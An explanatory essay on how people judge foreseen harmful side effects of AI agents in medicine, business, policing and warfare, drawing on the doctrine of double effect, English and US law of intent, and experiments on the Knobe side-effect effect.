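# How people judge the foreseen side effects of AI agents in medicine, business, policing and warfare

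## Foreseen harm, double effect and oblique intent

An AI agent is a software system or robot that chooses its own actions in pursuit of a goal. Some of those actions cause harm that the agent predicted. A system that runs a farm may choose the most profitable crop while predicting that the fertiliser will pollute a river. A system that selects military targets may recommend a strike while predicting that a civilian will die. These harms are foreseen side effects, which are outcomes the agent expects from its action but neither aims at nor needs for its goal.

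People argued about foreseen side effects long before computers existed. Catholic theologians developed the doctrine of double effect, which sets out when a person may cause a harm they foresee but do not intend. Judges had to decide whether a killer who knew that death would follow, but did not want it, was a murderer. Since the early 2000s, experimenters have given people short stories about such harms and recorded their judgments. Most of this work concerns human agents, but people now use its concepts to judge machines.

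People make several kinds of judgment about a foreseen harm: whether the agent brought it about intentionally (intentionality), whether the act was wrong (wrongness), whether the agent was allowed to do it (permissibility), and what the agent deserves for having done it (blame). Any of these may vary with the domain in which the agent acts, since doctors, farmers, police officers and soldiers have different roles and are subject to different rules.

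### Five routes to the same death

Suppose an agent manages a farm and controls a fleet of spraying drones. A brush fire has cut off ten farm workers. The agent sends the drones out with a chemical, and the fumes drift to a neighbouring house and kill a man with weak lungs who could not get out in time. The death could have had any of five roles in the agent's forecast and plan.

- An unforeseen accident: the agent's records list the house as empty, and no prediction of a death enters its choice.
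- A known risk: the agent puts the chance of a death at one in ten and sprays the fire.
- A foreseen side effect: the agent puts the chance at 99 in 100 and sprays the fire. The chemical smothers the flames and saves the workers, and the death contributes nothing.
- A harm used as a means: the chemical cannot stop this fire. The regional fire service, however, releases its one aircraft only after a confirmed death, so the agent sends the fumes to the house in order that the death will bring the aircraft.
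- A harm that is the goal: the farm's owner wants the neighbour dead and has made his death the agent's objective. The fire is only the occasion.

One way to tell a foreseen side effect from a means is to ask whether the plan would still work if the harm didn't happen. If the neighbour is away for the day, the rescue still succeeds where his death was a side effect, but where it was a means, the plan fails and the agent has to find another victim. Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, gives the example of a runaway tram's driver, who steers away from five men on one track towards one man on another. If the one man finds a foothold and escapes, the driver does not "leap off and brain him with a crowbar". But if a judge frames an innocent man to calm a murderous mob and the man proves hard to hang, the judge must have him killed some other way.

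A known risk differs from a foreseen side effect only in how likely the harm is, so anyone who wants to separate a one in ten chance of harm from a 99 in 100 chance has to choose where to draw the line.

### One example in four domains

Comparisons between domains easily go wrong because real hospitals and battlefields differ in the stakes, the odds and the victims all at once. The four versions below keep all three the same. In each, the agent's goal is to save ten people who will otherwise die. The only action that will save them releases fumes. The agent predicts a 99% chance that the fumes will kill one person next door, who has weak lungs and cannot get out in time, and whose death would not help save the ten.

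| Domain | Agent | The ten people | The action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Dosing agent | Patients with a deadly infection | Releases a drug as a mist through the ward |
| Business | Farm manager | Workers cut off by a brush fire | Sprays the fire with a smothering chemical |
| Policing | Patrol planner | Hostages whom a gunman is about to shoot | Sends a patrol to fire tear gas into the building |
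| Warfare | Targeting system | People in a shelter, under threat from a rocket launcher | Directs a strike that sets the launcher's fuel alight |

If people judge these four deaths differently, the reason must be the domain, since the number of lives and the odds are the same in all four. The domains differ in who the agent works for, what it owes to the victim, and which rules apply. The hospital, for instance, has a duty of care towards the victim, who is also its patient.

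This control makes the cases somewhat less realistic. Farms exist to make money, so in a more typical business case a harvest would replace the ten lives. But that substitution would change the worth of the goal along with the domain. In medicine, the harm more often falls on the patient who benefits from the treatment and has agreed to it.

An AI agent can be said to foresee a death if it has a model of its surroundings, the model yields a probability for the death, and that probability is available to the procedure that picks the action. Using the word this way doesn't require settling whether software has a mind. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) takes this approach in its formal definition of intent. The agent's picture of the world, which may be wrong, is represented as a causal diagram, and the agent's expectations are derived from that diagram. In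 one of the paper's examples, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to murder him when he loses control of the car from nerves and kills a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Louis did not intentionally kill his uncle, because nothing in his picture of the world connected the pedestrian with his uncle. Likewise, a patrol-planning system whose model leaves out the resident next door has not foreseen that resident's death, even if the address is in a database it never consulted. A warning in a language model's output is weaker evidence of foresight than a forecast used to choose the action, since the model may produce the warning without it affecting what the model does next.

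### The doctrine of double effect

The doctrine of double effect holds that a harm may be permissible as a foreseen side effect of a proportionate good when the same harm would be wrong as a means or an end. Philosophers usually credit it to the thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas, though interpreters dispute whether he meant to state a general principle. He asked only whether a person may kill an attacker. In *Whether it is lawful to kill a man in self-defense*, CCEL's English text of the passage, he answers that one act can have two effects, one intended and the other "beside the intention". Self-defence saves the defender and kills the aggressor. It is lawful if the defender intends only to save their own life, but becomes unlawful if they use more force than that requires.

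Aquinas adds two details that bear on AI agents. He makes an exception for people with public authority, such as soldiers and officers of a court, who may intend to kill for the common good, so his verdict depends on the role of the person who acts. His next article covers killing by chance. Someone whose lawful occupation results in a death is guilty of it only if they failed to take due care. On that view, a wrong entry in the farm's records excuses the farm only if somebody had taken due care over the records.

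Later writers turned the passage into a test with four conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* gives the version that the theologian Joseph Mangan published in 1949. In paraphrase:

1. The action is good in itself, or at least indifferent.
2. The agent intends the good effect and does not intend the bad one.
3. The bad effect is not the means to the good effect.
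4. There is a proportionately grave reason for permitting the bad effect.

The farm manager's foreseen side effect meets the conditions of double effect. Spraying a fire is harmless in itself, the plan aims at the rescue, the workers would live whether or not the neighbour breathed the fumes, and ten people are saved while one dies. In the version where the neighbour's death brings the aircraft, the same number of people live and die, but the plan fails the third condition because the death is a means to the rescue.

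Many modern accounts add a fifth condition, which Michael Walzer argued for in his 1977 work on war: the agent must try to keep the foreseen harm small, even if this means accepting some loss or risk itself. If the drones could have approached from the other side and blown the fumes over an empty field, the farm manager's choice was wrong even though the benefit was proportionate to the harm.

The doctrine therefore does not permit every foreseen side effect. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a doctor may not treat the pain of kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine and justify it by saying that the death was merely foreseen. Some harms used as a means are also permissible, as when surgeons amputate limbs to save lives. The traditional Catholic version includes an absolute ban on killing the innocent as a means. In the milder secular versions, a reason good enough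 to justify a harm as a side effect may not justify the same harm as a means.

Foot took the doctrine seriously because it explains two reactions that otherwise look inconsistent. Most people would let the tram driver steer towards the one man, and most are appalled at the judge who has one innocent man hanged to save five hostages. Both trade one life for five, but only the judge aims at a death. Foot came to reject this explanation, though, and her counterexample has the same structure as the four versions above. Five hospital patients will live if the staff manufacture a certain gas, but the process releases lethal fumes into the room of another patient, who cannot be moved. His death helps nobody, so it is a side effect. Foot still thinks making the gas is plainly different from letting one patient die because five others need the same scarce drug.

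Foot's alternative distinguishes a strict duty not to injure people from a weaker duty to bring them aid. The tram driver will injure somebody whatever he does, so he should injure as few as possible. The judge and the hospital in the gas case would each inflict an injury in order to bring aid. This standard raises an objection to all four agents in the table that Mangan's conditions do not, because each kills one person to rescue others from a danger that it did not create. Foot does not say that this is never allowed. Her essay makes foreseen side effects harder to justify than the doctrine does, and it suggests that people who condemn such a harm need not be confusing it with an intended one.

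*Actions, intentions, and consequences* (Quinn, 1989) defends the doctrine by basing its central distinction on whether the agent involves the victim on purpose. In direct agency, harm comes to people at least partly from the agent's "deliberately involving them in something" to further a purpose that their involvement serves. In indirect agency, the agent intends nothing of that sort for the victims, or what it intends for them does not contribute to the harm. Quinn argues that direct agency needs a stronger justification because it treats the victim as available for the agent's purposes. The farm manager's plan uses the neighbour whose death brings the aircraft, but not the neighbour who dies of drifting fumes.

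### The closeness objection

The line between means and side effect depends on how one describes the plan, and someone determined enough can describe almost any plan so that the harm is not part of it. In Foot's example, a fat man is stuck in the mouth of a cave, trapping a party of cavers behind him as floodwater rises. They have a stick of dynamite, and they might say that they do not want to kill him, "only to blow him into small pieces", and that his death is a foreseen consequence of that. The excuse is obviously absurd, but it is hard to say why, because his death is not, strictly, what opens the passage.

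The same argument can be made about the standard pair of examples in this literature. A tactical bomber destroys a military target, foreseeing that civilians nearby will die, while a terror bomber kills civilians to break the enemy's morale. Jonathan Bennett observed that the terror bomber needs the civilians only to seem dead until the war is over. If only the narrowest description of a plan counts as intended, the doctrine becomes what McMahan (1994), in *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect*, calls "limitlessly permissive". The farm manager could use the same defence, since the fire service reacts to a report of a death and the plan requires only that report.

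One reply is that a harm isn't a side effect if it is too close to what the agent strictly intends. That seems right about the dynamite, but there is no agreed measure of closeness. Quinn's version of double effect was meant to avoid the need for one. The terror bomber deliberately involves the civilians in an explosion because their involvement serves his purpose, and they die as a result. On Quinn's version, it doesn't matter whether the plan required them to die or only to appear dead.

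Fischer, Ravizza and Copp (1993), in *Quinn on Double Effect*, doubt that this works. Jack wants to ask Mary for a date in private, so he lures Sam out of the library with a made-up story about music at a coffeehouse. On the drive there, a drunken driver hits and kills Sam. Jack deliberately involved Sam in something for his own purposes, and Sam died as a result, yet Jack is hardly the kind of agent the doctrine is about. One could tighten the definition so that the harm must come from exactly the aspect of the involvement that served the agent's purpose. That would exclude Jack, but it would also exclude the terror bomber, because it was the appearance of death that served the bomber's purpose, so the problem of closeness returns. The example causes trouble partly because Jack did not foresee the death, and Fischer and his colleagues go on to consider a version of Quinn's line restricted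 to foreseen harms. That version excludes Jack but does not by itself settle how close an apparent death is to a real one.

*Intention and Wrongdoing* (2021), a book-length defence of double effect, argues instead that critics have exaggerated the problem of closeness and that the doctrine needs no criterion for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reviews the proposals and finds no clear resolution. It also raises a related worry about the side-effect effect, which is people's tendency to call a bad foreseen side effect intentional and a good one unintentional. A moral judgement may therefore already have shaped the description on which the doctrine relies.

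The doctrine still works in clear cases, since nobody needs a theory of closeness to see that the neighbour's death does nothing to put out the fire. The objection matters when a designer has to write the distinction down, because a rule against killing as a means is of little use until somebody decides whether it covers triggering a death report.

### Permissibility and the agent's reasons

T. M. Scanlon's objection would stand even if everyone agreed on what counts as a means. In his part of Scanlon and Dancy's *Intention and Permissibility*, a commander describes a planned raid to the prime minister. The bombs will destroy a munitions plant and kill civilians, which will probably weaken support for the war. The commander asks whether the raid is permissible. It would be very odd for the prime minister to reply that this depends on which of those effects the commander will have in mind.

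Scanlon argues that people confuse two uses of a moral principle. Before acting, an agent can use it to decide which facts count for and against the act. Afterwards, others can use the same principle to criticise how the agent reasoned. If someone breaks a promise for profit, the fault in their reasoning is greed, but the act is wrong because they had promised. Similarly, terror bombing is unjustified whatever the pilot is thinking. The principles of war allow deadly force only for a military objective, with due care and in proportion, and frightening civilians is not such an objective.

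Judith Jarvis Thomson, whose work Scanlon draws on, describes a dying patient in great pain who wants a drug that will relieve the pain and also kill. The doctor dislikes the patient and relishes the thought of the death. She has a serious moral fault and deserves criticism, but giving the drug is still permissible, and the patient does not have to wait for a kinder doctor to come on duty.

McMahan (2009), in *Intention, Permissibility, Terrorism, and War*, replies that defenders of double effect never supposed that people find out what they may do by inspecting their own intentions. A conscientious agent usually has no settled intention until they have decided whether the act is permissible. A terror bomber does have one, and we can sensibly tell him that this intention is a reason not to drop the bombs. McMahan also distinguishes what is permissible given the agent's beliefs, given the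 available evidence and given the facts. The same act can be permissible in one of these senses and impermissible in another, which matters for any machine whose forecast is wrong.

His most effective argument is that the objection would also rule out the distinction between killing and letting die. Suppose you may refuse to save a stranger from a murderer because the recoil of your only gun would break several of your bones. Most people will still say that you may not shoot the stranger yourself to keep his organs in good condition for several patients who need them, even though he would die at the same time anyway and loses nothing by it. But then what is permissible depends on a fact about the agent, whether it kills or merely lets die, although the victim is no worse off. Critics who accept that can hardly dismiss intention on the ground that it, too, is a fact about the agent.

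Philosophers still disagree about double effect. By McMahan's own account, it had probably become a minority position among moral philosophers by 2009. Scanlon leaves open that intention may determine permissibility in cases he has not explained, and Wołk notes that Scanlon's later critique targets a strict version of the doctrine, in which intention alone determines whether an act is permissible. The dispute matters less for foreseen side effects, because both sides ask whether the good was sufficient to justify the harm and whether the agent took care. They disagree about why using someone as a means is wrong.

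The evidence suggests that people do not follow Scanlon's division of labour in practice. *Mens Rea in Moral Judgment and Criminal Law*, by Giffin and Lombrozo, reviews experiments in which an agent's mental state affected judgments of wrongness, permissibility, blame and punishment, with the largest effects on wrongness and permissibility. If people considered intention only when assessing the person, we would expect the largest effect to be on blame. The comparison is loose, because "mental state" in these studies covers ignorance as well as the finer difference between intending and foreseeing. Still, the findings are reason enough not to treat an answer about blame as a substitute for an answer about permissibility.

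### Oblique intent in English law

Courts have to decide whether a foreseen harm counts as intended, because in many legal systems intention separates murder from lesser crimes. The term "oblique intention" comes from Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher and legal reformer, who used it for consequences that a person merely foresees, as opposed to the direct intention of ends and means. In law, oblique intent now means that someone who knows a harm is virtually certain to follow from their actions may be treated as intending it.

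English judges took almost four decades to settle how certain the harm must be. In 1960 the House of Lords, then the highest court, held that a driver had committed murder when he drove off with a policeman clinging to his car and killed him. Foresight of a "likely" death or grave injury was enough, and the judges assumed the driver had foreseen whatever a reasonable person would have. Parliament reversed the decision in 1967, and since then courts have had to consider what the accused actually foresaw. In 1974 the Lords voted three to two to uphold the murder conviction of a woman who had set fire to her romantic rival's house and killed the rival's children. The three judges in the majority disagreed about whether she had to foresee a high probability, a probability or a serious risk.

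A 1985 case narrowed the test to something close to certainty. Lord Bridge gave the example of a man who boards a plane to escape pursuit, knowing that it is bound for Manchester. He intends to go to Manchester, even if it is the last place he wants to be. A year later, the Court of Appeal heard the case of a man who had poured paraffin through a front door and lit it, killing a child. The court gave trial judges wording for directing juries, who were to ask whether death or serious injury was a virtual certainty, barring some unforeseen intervention, and whether the defendant had realised this.

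The House of Lords' *Regina v. Woollin* (1998) confirmed that test. Woollin had lost his temper and thrown his three-month-old son on to a hard surface, and the child died of a skull fracture. The prosecution accepted that he had not wanted to cause serious injury. The trial judge told the jury that it could find intention if Woollin had realised there was a "substantial risk" of such injury, and the jury convicted him of murder. The Lords replaced the murder conviction with manslaughter because the phrase "substantial risk" blurred the line between intention and recklessness. Lord Steyn wrote that the effect of the correct direction is that "a result foreseen as virtually certain is an intended result."

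Lawyers still disagree over whether such foresight is itself intention or only evidence from which a jury may find intention. The law-journal commentary *Woollin* read the 1985 decision mostly as treating foresight as evidence, with an exception for results that the defendant foresaw as a "moral certainty". Lord Steyn accepted that the test lets some dangerous people escape a murder conviction. For example, a terrorist whose bomb kills a member of the disposal team has probably not foreseen that death as virtually certain. A manslaughter conviction, which can carry a life sentence, is available in such cases.

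### "Knowingly" and "recklessly" in the United States

The Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute drafted in 1962 as a template for state legislatures, ranks four states of mind instead of stretching the word "intention". A person acts purposely if the harm is their aim, knowingly if they are aware that the harm is practically certain, recklessly if they consciously disregard "a substantial and unjustifiable risk" of it, and negligently if they unreasonably fail to see the risk. Around two-thirds of US states have adopted at least parts of the Code, according to *Contrasting Guilty Minds* (Mott and Solomon, 2026).

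A separate level for knowledge fits how the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart thought about foreseen side effects. If a man realises that his act will kill people he does not aim to kill, it is misleading to say that he killed them "unintentionally", because that suggests an accident. Hart did not want to say "intentionally" either, and "knowingly" avoids both words. In the experiments that Mott and Solomon cite, ordinary speakers are less careful and treat acting knowingly as one way of acting intentionally.

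Mott and Solomon also found that whether people apply one of these terms depends on which other terms they see. In the first three studies, mock jurors were less likely to say that an agent had caused a harm "knowingly" when they could say "recklessly" instead, even when they were given the legal definitions. In a fourth study, participants were still less likely to say "knowingly" when "recklessly" appeared only in the instructions and they could not apply it to the agent. In a fifth, mentioning "negligently" in the same way made them less likely to say "recklessly". People's answers about whether an AI agent harmed someone knowingly will therefore depend partly on which other terms the experimenter includes.

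### Where the doctrine and the law part company

Applied to the farm manager's five cases, with a human being in the agent's place, the standards line up as follows.

| The neighbour's death | Double effect | English law of murder | Model Penal Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unforeseen accident | Turns on due care | Not intended | Negligent, or no fault |
| Known risk, one in ten | Permissible if proportionate | Not intended | Reckless, if the risk is unjustifiable |
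| Foreseen side effect, 99 in 100 | Permissible if proportionate | Jury may find intention | Knowing |
| Means | Wrong, or much harder to justify | Intended | Purposeful |
| Goal | Wrong | Intended | Purposeful |

Double effect and English law conflict in the row for the foreseen side effect. Double effect groups that death with the known risk, because the agent has no use for the death in either case. English law groups it with death as a means or as a goal, because the agent was sure it would happen. The same death can therefore be permissible under the doctrine and intended under the law.

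Double effect and oblique intent often agree where they seem to conflict. Foot describes merchants who sold cooking oil they knew to be poisonous. They did not want to kill their customers, but they are murderers in law. Defenders of double effect can accept this, since earning a living does not justify killing people. A real conflict requires a good large enough to satisfy the fourth condition, as in the rescue of the ten workers. Even then, the two standards address different questions. A finding of intention establishes the mental element of a crime, and a separate defence, such as self-defence, may still excuse or justify the act. Under double effect, justification is part of the test from the start. The Model Penal Code uses both approaches, since taking a risk is reckless only if the risk is unjustifiable, while knowledge carries no such condition. Lord Steyn warned that "intent" need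 not have precisely the same meaning throughout the criminal law.

Legal tests for foreseen harm depend on certainty, which makes them a poor fit for machines that forecast in numbers. If the farm manager's estimate of the chance of death falls from 99 in 100 to 80 in 100, its plan is the same and so is the judgment under double effect, but the death probably no longer meets the virtual-certainty test and is treated as recklessness instead. An operator could then improve its legal position by running an agent that predicts less well. American law partly addresses this, because "knowingly" can cover people who deliberately keep themselves ignorant.

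## When people call a side effect intentional

Double effect and the criminal law both depend on what an agent intended. People make a related judgment when they say that somebody did something "intentionally". Philosophers used to disagree about whether that word can apply to a foreseen side effect, with Alfred Mele holding that it never could and Michael Bratman that it sometimes could. Knobe (2003), in *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language*, asked people in a Manhattan park and found that their answers depended on whether the side effect was good or bad.

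### The chairman and the lieutenant

In Knobe's first experiment, 78 participants each read one of two versions of a story. In the first, a vice-president tells the chairman of a company's board that a new programme will increase profits and also harm the environment. The chairman answers that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and just wants to make as much profit as he can. They start the programme, and the harm follows. The second version replaces "harm" with "help". In the harm group, 82% said the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally, while only 23% of the help group said he had helped it intentionally.

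The two chairmen have the same plan. Each expects the side effect, doesn't need it for his profits, and says he is indifferent to it. Both groups should have said yes if expecting an outcome were enough to make it intentional, and no if the agent also had to want it.

Knobe then tested a battlefield version of the story on 42 new participants. A lieutenant orders a squad to the top of a hill. The sergeant warns him that this will take the soldiers into the enemy's line of fire and that some will die, and the lieutenant replies that he cares only about taking the hill. In the other version, the same order takes the soldiers out of the line of fire and saves them. Among participants who read about the harm, 77% said the lieutenant had intentionally put the soldiers in the line of fire, while 30% of those who read about the rescue said he had intentionally taken them out of it.

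The lieutenant's story is a less clear example of a side effect than the chairman's, because readers were asked whether he intentionally put the soldiers in the line of fire, not whether he intentionally caused their deaths. Sending soldiers to an exposed hilltop is almost the same act as putting them in the line of fire. The similar percentages are also weak evidence that people judge business and war alike, because each version had only about 20 readers and the stories differ in the victims, the severity of the harm and the lieutenant's duty to his own men.

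Participants in both experiments also rated blame or praise from 0 to 6. Blame for the bad effects averaged 4.8 and praise for the good ones 1.4, and people who gave more of either were more likely to call the effect intentional (a correlation of 0.53). Knobe suggested that this difference might explain why people called the bad effects intentional more often than the good ones. He also gave up a view he had argued for in 1997 with the psychologist Bertram Malle, that people call an effect intentional only if the agent was trying to bring it about.

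Knobe's later review, *Person as scientist, person as moralist* (2010), reports that people do not on the whole agree that the chairman "intended" to harm the environment, although they come closer to agreeing with this than with the claim that he intended to help it in the other version of the story. So someone can say that he harmed the environment "intentionally" without thinking that he aimed at the harm, which is what "intending" it means in the doctrine of double effect. A survey in which most people say that an AI agent polluted a river intentionally would not show that they think pollution was its goal.

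### Replications with the public and with judges

Experimenters have since found the same pattern among Hindi speakers and four-year-olds. *Quantifying the Knobe effect* (Schmidt-Petri, Labarca-Pinto and Schröder, 2026) gives the most precise estimate of its size, based on a random sample of 2,295 people who read a shortened German version of the chairman story. In the harm version, 90.5% said that the chairman had acted intentionally, compared with 7.5% in the help version, a gap of 83 percentage points (95% confidence interval: 81 to 85). Knobe found a gap of 59 points, and nearly all the other studies that used the same story also found a smaller gap than the German study.

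The sample was large enough for the team to look for differences between groups as well. The table gives the estimated change in the gap, adjusted for the other characteristics they measured.

| Group | Compared with | Change in the gap, in points |
|---|---|---|
| First-generation immigrants | Natives | −20 |
| People with children under nine | People with no children at home | −13 |
| Members of a religious community | People without a religious affiliation | −7 |
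| Managers | Non-managers | +11 |
| Women | Men | +5 (weak evidence) |

These figures are suggestive at best, because Schmidt-Petri and colleagues had no strong hypotheses in advance, tested many characteristics and did not correct for the number of tests. Together, the characteristics explain very little, since people's answers depend almost entirely on which story they read. The result for managers is still interesting for a study of domains. Managers were more likely than other people to call the harm intentional, but they didn't blame the chairman any more for it. The team guesses that managers find it easier to see the decision from the chairman's position.

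In the rest of the sample, too, the 110 people who said that the chairman had not harmed the environment intentionally still gave him an average of 3.7 for blame on a scale from 1 to 6, compared with 5.3 among those who said that he had. Many people evidently think an agent can deserve considerable blame for a harm it did not cause intentionally.

People with legal training also show the effect, even though legal tests of intention do not depend on whether the outcome was good or bad. Kneer and Bourgeois-Gironde (2017), in *Mens rea ascription, expertise and outcome effects*, gave both versions of the chairman story to 36 French judges, who had almost 17 years' experience on average. 86% of the judges called the harm intentional, and 11% called the help intentional. Reading both versions gave them a chance to notice the mismatch, but 78% still answered the two differently. The same researchers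 also surveyed 59 French lawyers and found a weaker effect, with 59% calling the harm intentional and 21% the help.

In a second experiment, 32 other judges read about the mayor of a beach town who approves a new road and says that he doesn't care about the environment. In the mild version, construction disturbs the animals for a while and then everything returns to normal. In the severe version, the animals die and the damage is lasting. The judges rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that the mayor had intentionally harmed the environment. The average rating was 3.3 for the mild version and 5.2 for the severe one, and blame rose by about as much.

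Some of that difference may come from the word "harmed", since a judge could reasonably doubt that a temporary disturbance harmed the environment. The researchers also didn't ask the judges to answer as they would in court. But if severity does raise intentionality judgments, a polluting farm and a lethal air strike differ in the severity of the harm as well as in domain, which complicates any comparison between them. The four versions of the fumes example avoid this problem because one person dies in each.

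### Bad outcomes, blame and broken norms

The simplest explanation is that people respond to moral valence, meaning whether the outcome is good or bad. They call a bad outcome intentional if the agent merely foresaw it, but a good one only if the agent also wanted it. Knobe came to see moral considerations as part of how the concept of intentional action works. Other researchers, including the psychologist Mark Alicke, regard the effect as a bias. They think people want to blame the chairman and exaggerate how intentionally he acted to justify the blame. If they are right, the effect should be weaker when people feel less urge to blame and stronger when the harm is worse. The judges' answers about the beach town fit the prediction about worse harms.

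Knobe reviews evidence against the bias account. Young and colleagues gave the chairman story to patients with damage to a part of the brain that supports emotional responses, and all of them called the harm intentional. Keys and Pizarro told participants that the chairman was generally a nice or a nasty person. This changed how much they blamed him but had no significant effect on whether they called the harm intentional. Guglielmo and Malle timed participants' answers and found that people generally judged intentionality before blame. The patient study is perhaps the weakest of this evidence because, as Alicke pointed out, people could be motivated to blame someone without feeling much emotion.

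Another of Knobe's experiments is stronger evidence against the idea that people call a side effect intentional because they quickly judge it to be bad, which the evidence above doesn't rule out. In one version, the head of a company in Nazi Germany makes changes that will raise profits and also violate a law whose purpose is to identify people by race and send them to concentration camps. In the other version, the changes fulfil the law's requirements. In both, he doesn't care about the law either way. The experiment had 41 participants. Among those who read about the violation, 81% called it intentional, compared with 31% of those who read about the fulfilment. McGuire (2014), in *Three Ambiguities in the Knobe Effect*, treats this as a clear counterexample to the claim that people call bad side effects intentional and good ones unintentional, because here violating the law was the good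 outcome.

Norms explain this case better. *Norms inform mental state ascriptions* (Uttich and Lombrozo, 2010) argues that people use an agent's conduct as evidence about its mind. Conforming to a norm reveals little, because most people do it, and for many different reasons, but someone who knowingly breaks a norm must have had a motive that outweighed it, so the breach reveals more about what they wanted or were prepared to accept. The effect would then not be irrational, because people would have better evidence about the mind of the chairman who pollutes than about the mind of the one who helps.

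Proft, Dieball and Rakoczy (2019) describe a related proposal by the philosopher Richard Holton. An agent violates a norm intentionally if it does so knowingly, but conforms to one intentionally only if the norm guides what it does. The helpful chairman knows that his programme is good for the environment, but this doesn't influence him, so he doesn't help intentionally.

Both proposals predict the effect for any norm that tells people what to do. Knobe found a smaller effect in a story about a film studio that hardly involves morality. In that study, 54% said that an executive had intentionally made the studio's films artistically worse, and 18% said that he had intentionally made them better. The beach town story is harder for these proposals to explain. Kneer and Bourgeois-Gironde point out that the mayor breaks the same norm in both versions, so a simple contrast between breaking and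 keeping a norm cannot explain why the judges answered differently. In *Testing the rational scientist model of the side-effect effect*, Papadopoulos tried to change the norms that people apply by giving the agents psychiatric diagnoses, but the results of the first series of studies went against the predictions.

### Attitudes and causes

Dean Pettit and Knobe start from what people expect an agent to feel. In their account, attitudes lie on a scale from strongly against an outcome to strongly in favour of it. Before readers consider the chairman, they have a default for the act, which is the attitude they would expect of anybody. The default is mildly in favour of helping the environment and mildly against harming it. Readers then judge how far the agent's actual attitude lies beyond the default, towards being in favour.

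The chairman's indifference is at the same point on the scale in both stories. That point is below the default for helping, so he seems less keen to help than he ought to be, but above the default for harming, so he seems too willing to harm. Knobe compares this to a teacher who gives an A for any score 20 points above the default and sets a lower default on a harder test, so a score that earns an A on the harder test may not earn one on the easier test.

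Knobe develops the model in detail only for the phrase "in favour", but it may explain why the effect occurs with so many other words. On a scale from 1 to 7, people's agreement that the chairman "decided" to harm the environment averaged 4.6, compared with 2.7 for deciding to help it. The model also predicts that the agent's feelings affect people's judgements, and McGuire reports experiments by Guglielmo and Malle that support this. When the chairman regretted the harm, the share of people who called it intentional fell to between 40% and 59%, depending on the wording. When the chairman in the help case welcomed the help, the share who called it intentional rose to 56%.

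Guglielmo and Malle themselves think instead that readers attribute different desires to the two chairmen, even though both say the same thing. A man who doesn't care about causing harm sounds fairly willing to cause it, whereas one who doesn't care about doing good sounds as if he doesn't want to do it. On this view, the stories were never properly matched. Knobe replies that the difference in perceived desire also needs explaining, and that desire can't account for similar effects on judgments of what caused an accident or a shortage. The two sides disagree about whether people see the same attitude in both chairmen but measure it from different starting points, or see two different attitudes.

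Quillien and German (2021), in *A simple definition of 'intentionally'*, explain the effect by causation. They propose that an agent brings about an outcome intentionally to the extent that the outcome depended, in the usual way, on how much the agent wanted it to happen or not to happen. People judge this dependence by imagining alternatives, and they most readily imagine the agent behaving as it should, in this case a chairman who cares about the environment. That chairman would have rejected the programme in the harm story, preventing the harm, but approved it in the help story, as the real chairman did. The real chairman's lack of concern therefore made a difference to the harm but not to the help.

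An example shows how the idea would apply to software. Suppose one crop earns the farm manager 100 more than the next best but does 50 units of damage to the river, and the agent's objective gives each unit a weight *w*. The agent plants the crop if 100 − 50*w* is greater than zero, so any weight above 2 would have prevented the damage. If the crop cleans the river by 50 units instead, the agent plants it if 100 + 50*w* is greater than zero. That holds for every weight from zero upwards, so a higher weight would not have changed the decision.

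Quillien and German tested the proposal on 198 people, who each read one version of the chairman story and rated two statements from 1 to 9. Agreement that the chairman's lack of concern had caused the outcome averaged 7.2 for the harm and 4.4 for the help. Agreement that he had acted intentionally averaged 7.3 for the harm and 3.1 for the help. They also tested a story much like that of Louis and his uncle, in which Alice accidentally runs over Bob, the man she was planning to kill. On a scale from 1 to 7, agreement averaged 2.8 that she killed him intentionally and 3.5 that her desire to kill him caused his death. In a version where she recognised him and accelerated, the ratings rose to 6.8 and 6.2.

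Judgments of causation and intentionality are clearly correlated in these results, but that doesn't establish which influences the other. A prior moral judgment could influence both. The gap in the chairman story was also larger for intentionality than for causation, so something else may be contributing. Still, this account covers accidents as well as side effects, and most competing accounts do not.

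### Is the effect an artefact of the question?

Some philosophers think the effect reflects how people answer questionnaires and reveals little about their concept of intentional action. Suppose a form asks whether your building has a bathroom, and its bathroom has been out of order for three years. You might tick "no", because you can guess what the form is for. Frederick Adams and Annie Steadman argued that participants do something similar with the chairman. On their account, saying that he didn't harm the environment intentionally would sound like an excuse, so participants say that he did, to make clear that he is to blame.

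Nichols and Ulatowski, who expected this explanation to be right, tested it by letting people say that the chairman was responsible for the harm but had not caused it intentionally. Participants no longer had to say "intentionally" to avoid excusing him, but they chose it as often as before. In a study by Zalla and colleagues, people with Asperger's syndrome, who tend to take questions literally, also gave the usual pattern of answers. Knobe adds that people are willing to say that the chairman harmed the environment "in order to" increase profits, but not that he helped it in order to do so. The explanation does not account for this difference, because refusing to say "in order to" would not sound like excusing him.

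McGuire objects instead that nearly all of the evidence comes from invented stories. Feltz and colleagues, and separately Wellen and Danks, had people judge real side effects, including some that the participants had caused themselves. Both groups found that these judgements differed substantially from those people make about hypothetical cases, and McGuire concludes that the side-effect effect is an artefact of thought experiments. That may go too far. Researchers can hardly let participants cause serious harm, so the real cases are likely to be milder than the invented ones, and the beach-town judges' answers suggest that mildness alone would shrink the effect. But the objection applies with some force to research on AI agents, because most participants have to judge the agents from a few sentences of description.

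### Robots in the chairman's place

Researchers have now replaced the chairman in the scenario with a robot. *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) reports that fine-tuned language models show the effect when they make the judgments, but here people are judging the machine. Nobody designed the explanations above with robots in mind, so the predictions in this table are extrapolations.

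| Explanation | If a robot replaces the chairman | If the story no longer describes the agent's attitudes |
|---|---|---|
| Moral valence | Same effect, since the outcome is just as bad | Same effect |
| Norm violation | Effect only if a breach seems to reveal something about the robot's mind | Same effect, if the breach still seems deliberate |
| Default attitude | Effect only if people expect a robot to care | Little or no effect, because readers assume the default |
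| Perceived desire | Effect only if people hear willingness in the robot's indifference | Possible reversal, because readers assume that agents want good effects and not bad ones |
| Causal strength | Effect only if people readily imagine the robot caring more | Weaker effect |

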